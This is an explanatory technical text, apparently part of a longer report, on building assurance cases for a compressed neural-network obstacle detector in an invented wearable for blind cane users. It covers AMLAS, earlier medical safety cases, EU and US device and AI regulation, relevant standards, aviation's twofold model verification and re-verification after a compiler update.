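Each test, proof or harm estimate covers only part of a device. An assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, joins them into a structured argument that the whole device is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start from that claim and divide it into smaller claims until a test result or document supports each one. They often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses arrows to link boxes for goals, assumptions and evidence.

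### A case for one device

An invented example is a chest-worn camera that vibrates when a branch, sign or other fixed obstacle is level with a blind walker's head. An 8-bit network on a microcontroller processes 2.5 images a second. The manufacturer intends the device for adults who already use a cane, when walking on pavements and footpaths by day, in dry weather, at up to 1.2 metres per second. The stated use excludes moving objects, kerbs, steps down and road crossings.

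The developers limit the miss rate to 10 per cent and false alarms to one per hour of walking. These limits support the top claim, which is that people have fewer injuries with a cane and a device that stays within the limits than with the cane alone.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the recordings represent the stated use | Counts of encounters by obstacle, light, season and place | Nobody recorded a kind of obstacle that users will meet |
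| Original model: it finds every kind of obstacle often enough | Recall for each kind on walks kept out of training | The compressed model may inherit its misses, and comparing the two will not reveal them |
| Compression: it adds at most two points to the miss rate, and no kind falls below its floor | Both models run on the same encounters | The test has too few thin branches to detect a large loss among them |
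| Deployed model: the chip gives the same warnings in time | Replay tests on the chip, and delays measured under load | Heat, wear and a dirty lens are missing from the replay |
| Miss rate: it is below 10 per cent | At most 21 misses in 300 encounters | Encounters on the same streets are not independent |
| User response: wearers react in time and keep using the cane | A trial of several months with blind cane users | Reliance may grow after the trial ends |
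| Monitoring: the manufacturer will notice a rise in misses | Self-tests, random recordings and reports of knocks | Most misses leave no trace |

The limit of 21 misses comes from the binomial calculation used earlier. A detector with a true miss rate of 10 per cent has a 4.6 per cent chance of missing 21 or fewer of 300 independent encounters, while one with a true miss rate of 5 per cent has a 95 per cent chance of passing.

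The claims about compression are needed even though this test covers the finished device, because the test limits only the average. A device that missed 21 of 30 thin branches and nothing else would still pass, but the comparison by kind of obstacle would expose such a loss.

The claim about user response has the weakest support. The harm estimate assumed that warnings prevent 37 per cent of contacts, a figure taken from a different device. With one false alarm per hour and the other inputs at their central values, this device would cause more injuries than it prevents if its warnings prevented less than about 16 per cent of contacts, even with a miss rate of 10 per cent.

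### AMLAS, and what compression adds

The best-known method for building such an argument around a learned component is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Each ends with a template argument that developers complete with their own evidence. Applied to the head-height device, the stages are:

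1. **Scoping.** Developers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide what the learned component must achieve, here a warning at least two metres before the obstacle.
2. **Requirements.** They translate this into terms that they can test on a model. For example, in 90 per cent of encounters, at least one picture taken between 4.4 and 2.0 metres away must produce a score above the alarm threshold.
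3. **Data.** They specify and collect separate data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train candidate models, record their decisions in a log and select one.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the selected model on data that the developers have not seen, prove properties of it, or do both.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model on the device, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and plan how it will respond to the model's errors.

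Findings at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The process takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS requires. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025), a peer-reviewed account of AMLAS, uses an object detector for driving as its example.

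Some of the guidance relies on a person who can take over. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a self-driving car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark for the pedestrian detector. A blind walker may not notice dusk and cannot take over from the camera by looking. The head-height device can measure the light in the same way, but it has to respond with a "cannot tell" signal.

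None of the six stages is about compression. The guidance tells engineers to check their assumptions about the target hardware, and to choose another model if the hardware is too weak for the first. It also requires evidence that the verification platform sufficiently represents the one in the product, but gives no template argument for this claim, numbered G5.6. Much of the assurance case for a compressed detector depends on G5.6, because a network tested at 32 bits on a server may behave differently at 8 bits on a microcontroller.

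Developers can fill the gap with four additions:

- The model log from stage 4 should also record the pruning level, the number format, the tool versions and the samples used for range calibration. Those samples form another dataset, which the team should keep separate from the verification data.
- The requirements from stage 2 should include a floor on recall for each kind of obstacle and a limit on how many detections compression may lose.
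- Verification in stage 5 should cover the compressed model, preferably on the wearable's own chip.
- The argument for G5.6 should rest on replay tests, which show how far results from the development computer hold on the device.

Architecture search fits into stage 4 with little change, since developers following AMLAS are already expected to compare many candidates. Hawkins and colleagues describe five models that all meet a minimum accuracy for every class, each best at a different class. Developers must then decide which class matters most, and the answer may differ between town and country.

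### What earlier cases demonstrated

#### A framework with numerical examples

Zhao and colleagues built their conservative Bayesian method, described earlier, into a safety case for neural networks. They support its top claim, that the network is sufficiently safe, mainly with a limit on the probability of failure per demand.

To connect the stages of development with this probability, they divide a network's error rate into three parts:

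total error = unavoidable error + error due to the structure + error due to training

For example, suppose that ambiguous pictures make an error rate of 1 per cent unavoidable, the best possible network of the chosen structure reaches 3 per cent, and the trained network reaches 5 per cent. The three parts are then 1, 2 and 2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss compression, but their division suggests that a smaller structure can raise the second part, and that rounding a finished network can raise the third by moving the network further from the best one.

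They also show how a proof could supply the initial confidence that the Bayesian method needs. If a tool proves that the answer stays correct in a region around each of many test inputs, and all inputs are equally likely, the error rate cannot exceed the share of inputs outside those regions. This works in their one-dimensional illustration, but not for pictures of 320 by 240 pixels. If each region allowed every value to change by one level, the regions for 1,000 recordings would cover less than one part in 10^444,000 of all possible pictures. The limit on the error rate would then be practically 100 per cent, so the proof would add nothing to the initial confidence.

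The published examples are numerical illustrations, and Zhao and colleagues left case studies on real systems for later. They also describe releasing a system on limited evidence, with restrictions on its use that the operator relaxes as experience accumulates. In their account, the operator carries the remaining risk. The operator of a wearable would be the blind walker, who has little means of judging that risk.

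#### A hypothetical heart-rhythm wearable

The closest precedent for a wearable comes from the UK's National Physical Laboratory. *Screening of Atrial Fibrillation using Wearable PPG Devices* (Alsuleman, Duncan and Thompson, 2025) describes a hypothetical wristband that measures the pulse with light. Doctors would give it to patients waiting for an electrocardiogram. It would report the likelihood of atrial fibrillation, the model's confidence and the length of recording the patient needs, so that the hospital could see urgent cases first.

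The team asked experts from universities, industry and the health service what could go wrong. The team's method breaks each risk into an event, its causes and its consequences, and rates the risk's likelihood and severity. It then adds a measure to reduce the risk and a quantity to monitor. For instance, a significant difference between the model's outputs for two groups of patients could reveal a bias.

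Alsuleman and colleagues carried out a risk analysis of a hypothetical product. They discussed the design and the measurement of trustworthiness but did not have time to carry them out. Their study therefore offers a way to find risks but no evidence about a compressed model. The hypothetical patient also has a safeguard that the blind walker lacks, because a doctor interprets the result and an electrocardiogram has to confirm it.

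#### A system already in hospital use

In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) worked with a real product, the Paige Prostate Suite, which highlights and grades suspected cancer in digitised tissue samples. The detection module had approval in the United States for checking diagnoses that pathologists had already made. In Europe, its regulatory marks also allowed pathologists to use it during their first reading.

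The researchers argue that approval does not settle whether a product is safe in a particular hospital, because hospitals work differently and connect it to different systems. They studied the product's introduction at one of three English hospital trusts. First they mapped every step from biopsy to diagnosis, then looked for hazards at each step and estimated the risks. For each hazard they could draw a "bow tie", a diagram with causes on the left, consequences on the right and safeguards between them. The safety case then combined these results as a basis for deployment and continued monitoring.

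The study shows that a team can build a safety case around an approved product in the place where it is used. For a wearable, the corresponding map would include charging it, putting it on, walking, feeling a vibration and stopping. That map would include a coat covering the lens as a hazard, which no test of the network would reveal. The comparison is limited because pathologists can examine the tissue themselves and overrule the software.

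Jia and colleagues and the laboratory's team both concentrated on how people use a device. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023) examined the model itself more closely in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*. They trained a network to predict blood sugar for an artificial pancreas, which adjusts insulin doses automatically, and used formal verification to check it against rules such as "insulin lowers blood sugar". Their case follows AMLAS in dividing the argument into development and deployment, but they did not develop the deployment half, which would have to cover changes in the model's behaviour on the device's own chip.

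### When is an aid a medical device in Europe?

Under the EU's medical-device rules, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states. The medical purposes listed in the regulation include compensation for a disability. A camera sold to warn blind people of branches fits this wording, but the same camera sold to record bicycle rides would not.

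The regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. As adopted in 2017, it places powered devices and software in class I, the lowest, unless a specific rule puts them higher. Such rules cover software that informs diagnosis or treatment or monitors the body. The head-height aid does neither, so it would probably be in class I. Its manufacturer would still have to reduce risks, evaluate the evidence and monitor the product after sale, but could declare conformity without an outside assessor. An atrial-fibrillation detector or a seizure alarm would normally be in class IIa or higher, so an outside assessor, called a notified body, would have to examine it.

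This difference also determines whether the AI counts as high-risk. Under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. The heart and seizure detectors would normally meet both conditions. The head-height aid probably would not, even though its user cannot see what it misses. The law's separate list of high-risk uses, which covers areas such as recruitment and policing, does not include walking aids either.

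High-risk status brings duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in phases. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. If the final text keeps the Commission's proposed division, the earlier date applies to the Act's separate list of high-risk uses and the later date to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the medical-device rules and their link to the AI Act, so manufacturers need to check the text in force when they apply.

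### The American rules

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or mitigate a disease or other condition, or to affect the body's structure or function. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally does not apply device requirements to low-risk products that only promote general health, such as an app that encourages people to walk more. A manufacturer could not easily describe a warning aid for blind people as a wellness product, because the aid is meant for people with a specific impairment and could injure them if it failed.

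US regulations define an "electronic vision aid" as a powered device that turns images of objects into sounds or touch signals for people with impaired vision. These devices are in class I and normally exempt from review before sale. A product can lose this exemption if it relies on fundamentally different technology, so a manufacturer using a neural network should ask the FDA whether its device is still exempt. If it is, people outside the company might never read the assurance case.

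The FDA's guidance on AI matters more for devices that need review, such as heart-rhythm detectors. A draft from January 2025 asks manufacturers to describe the model, its data, its performance in different patient groups and how they plan to monitor it. Separate guidance, first finalized in December 2024, lets manufacturers seek advance approval for a plan of future changes. The plan covers the intended changes, the method for testing each one, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. Manufacturers can then make these changes without a new submission if they pass the agreed tests.

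### Three standards for risk, software and alarms

Manufacturers usually follow international standards to show that they meet such laws. Three are especially relevant to a warning device:

- **ISO 14971** (2019) is about risk management. Manufacturers identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks and judge what remains. They continue to collect information after sale. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer has to justify one. Safer design comes before alarms and other protective measures, and written warnings come last. An instruction to "keep using the cane" is therefore the weakest kind of safeguard.
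- **IEC 62304** (2006, amended in 2015) is about medical software. It has three safety classes, depending on whether a failure could cause no injury, a minor injury or a serious one, and the higher classes require more documentation and testing. A branch can cause stitches or broken teeth, so the head-height aid would not belong in the lowest. For the higher classes, manufacturers must also control the tools that could affect the software, including compiler versions.
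- **IEC 60601-1-8** (2006, last amended in 2020) is about alarms on medical electrical equipment. Manufacturers rank each alarm by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen, and must make urgent alarms distinguishable from others. The standard requires a visual signal for every alarm, which does not help a blind user, so the manufacturer has to add sound or vibration and test it with wearers.

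None of these editions has a specific requirement for quantising or pruning a neural network, but their general rules still apply. A lost detection is a possible cause of harm under ISO 14971, and conversion to 8 bits is a software change that the manufacturer must control under IEC 62304. But a manufacturer could follow all three without comparing how well the original and compressed models detect each kind of hazard, unless someone had already identified uneven losses across hazards as a risk.

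### Why aviation verifies the model twice

European aviation guidance deals more directly with the step from the trained network to the device. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) published the second issue of its concept paper on AI in March 2024 and a proposed third issue in June 2026. The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Comments on it were due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). A separate November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications was a step towards binding rules.

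The guidance distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, and sets separate objectives for each. Christensen and colleagues cite, for example, LM-10 for the trained model and IMP-11 for the inference model. Developers must meet both objectives, each of which requires verification against the stated requirements. EASA's 2024 issue also lists pruning and quantisation among the optimisations whose effects developers should document and assess.

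*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains the process, which engineers draw as a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, the team trains and verifies the model. It then writes a precise description of the model's calculations, leaving out details that matter only in training, such as the learning rate. In the second V, engineers use this description to build the version for the aircraft and check that it reproduces the trained model correctly.

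Compression makes it harder to define a correct copy. An 8-bit version of a 32-bit network gives different scores by design, so it cannot pass a test for identical outputs. Engineers could quantise the network in the first V, verify it there and include the integer arithmetic and rounding rules in the description. They can then require identical results in the second V. Otherwise, they need to state in advance how large a difference they will accept and show that a difference of that size does not cause too many misses.

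The head-height device could follow the same plan without any legal duty to do so.

### A new compiler changes the program

Suppose the manufacturer has sold the head-height device for a year when the chip's supplier releases a new compiler meant to lower energy use. The engineers rebuild the program with it but do not retrain the network, and the weight file is identical.

The new compiler can still change the results. The old program rounds two values of 2.4 to 2 and adds them to get 4. The new compiler merges these steps, so the program rounds only the sum, 4.8, to 5. The new answer is more accurate, but the alarm threshold was set for the old program's scores. Kushner and colleagues point out that tools for running networks on small devices are designed for throughput rather than safety or correctness.

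| Evidence | What to do after the compiler change |
|---|---|
| Stated use and hazard analysis | Keep, but check for new hazards such as longer delays |
| Data and tests of the original model | Keep |
| Comparison of the original and compressed models on a computer | Keep as evidence about the weights and number format only |
| Proofs about scores | Repeat if they assume the old rounding or order of operations |
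| Replay tests on the chip | Repeat in full, by kind of obstacle |
| Delay, memory, heat and battery life | Repeat |
| Alarm threshold and false-alarm rate | Check on recordings set aside for this purpose, and reset the threshold if the scores have shifted |
| Reference scores for self-tests and limits for the "cannot tell" signal | Recalculate |
| Field test of 300 encounters | Keep if the replay leaves enough margin; otherwise repeat |
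| Trial with wearers | Keep unless warnings become later, more frequent or different in feel |
| Field monitoring | Count results for the new version separately |

In the replay, the engineers run 1,000 recorded encounters through both versions. The new program misses 12 obstacles that the old one detected and detects 8 that the old one missed. Its miss rate is therefore 0.4 percentage points higher, with an upper limit of about 1.1 at 95 per cent confidence, which is within the two-point margin. But if 100 of the encounters involve thin branches, and these include nine of the losses and none of the gains, recall for thin branches falls by nine percentage points. The new program may then fall below the minimum recall for thin branches, although it passes overall.

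The engineers also have to decide whether the old field test still supports the 10 per cent limit. If the device missed 12 of the 300 encounters, the upper limit on its miss rate was 6.4 per cent. Adding the 1.1 points from the replay gives 7.5 per cent, which leaves enough margin. If it missed 21, the old limit was just under 10 per cent, and the sum is about 11. The manufacturer then needs a new field test, even though nothing suggests that the device has become much worse. (The sum holds with at least 90 per cent confidence, because either limit could be wrong, and it assumes that the recordings represent real encounters.)

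The new program's speed can matter as much as its scores. If it uses less energy but processes only two pictures a second, the device has four chances to detect a branch in time instead of five. The engineers would then have to repeat the field test or show from complete recordings that the fifth picture rarely made a difference.

Under the aviation scheme, the evidence for the trained model would remain valid, and the engineers would repeat the verification of the inference model. With an FDA change plan, the manufacturer could list new compiler versions as a planned change and agree on the replay tests and pass marks beforehand. For a class I aid, the manufacturer would normally decide alone, so it should write down the pass marks before seeing the results.

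AMLAS requires developers to repeat its deployment stage for every update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes "continuous assurance cases", in which evidence from use can strengthen, weaken or overturn earlier claims. In practice, each test result in the case needs a label with the versions of the weights, compiler, program and chip it applies to, so that when one of them changes, the team can find every claim that depended on the old version.
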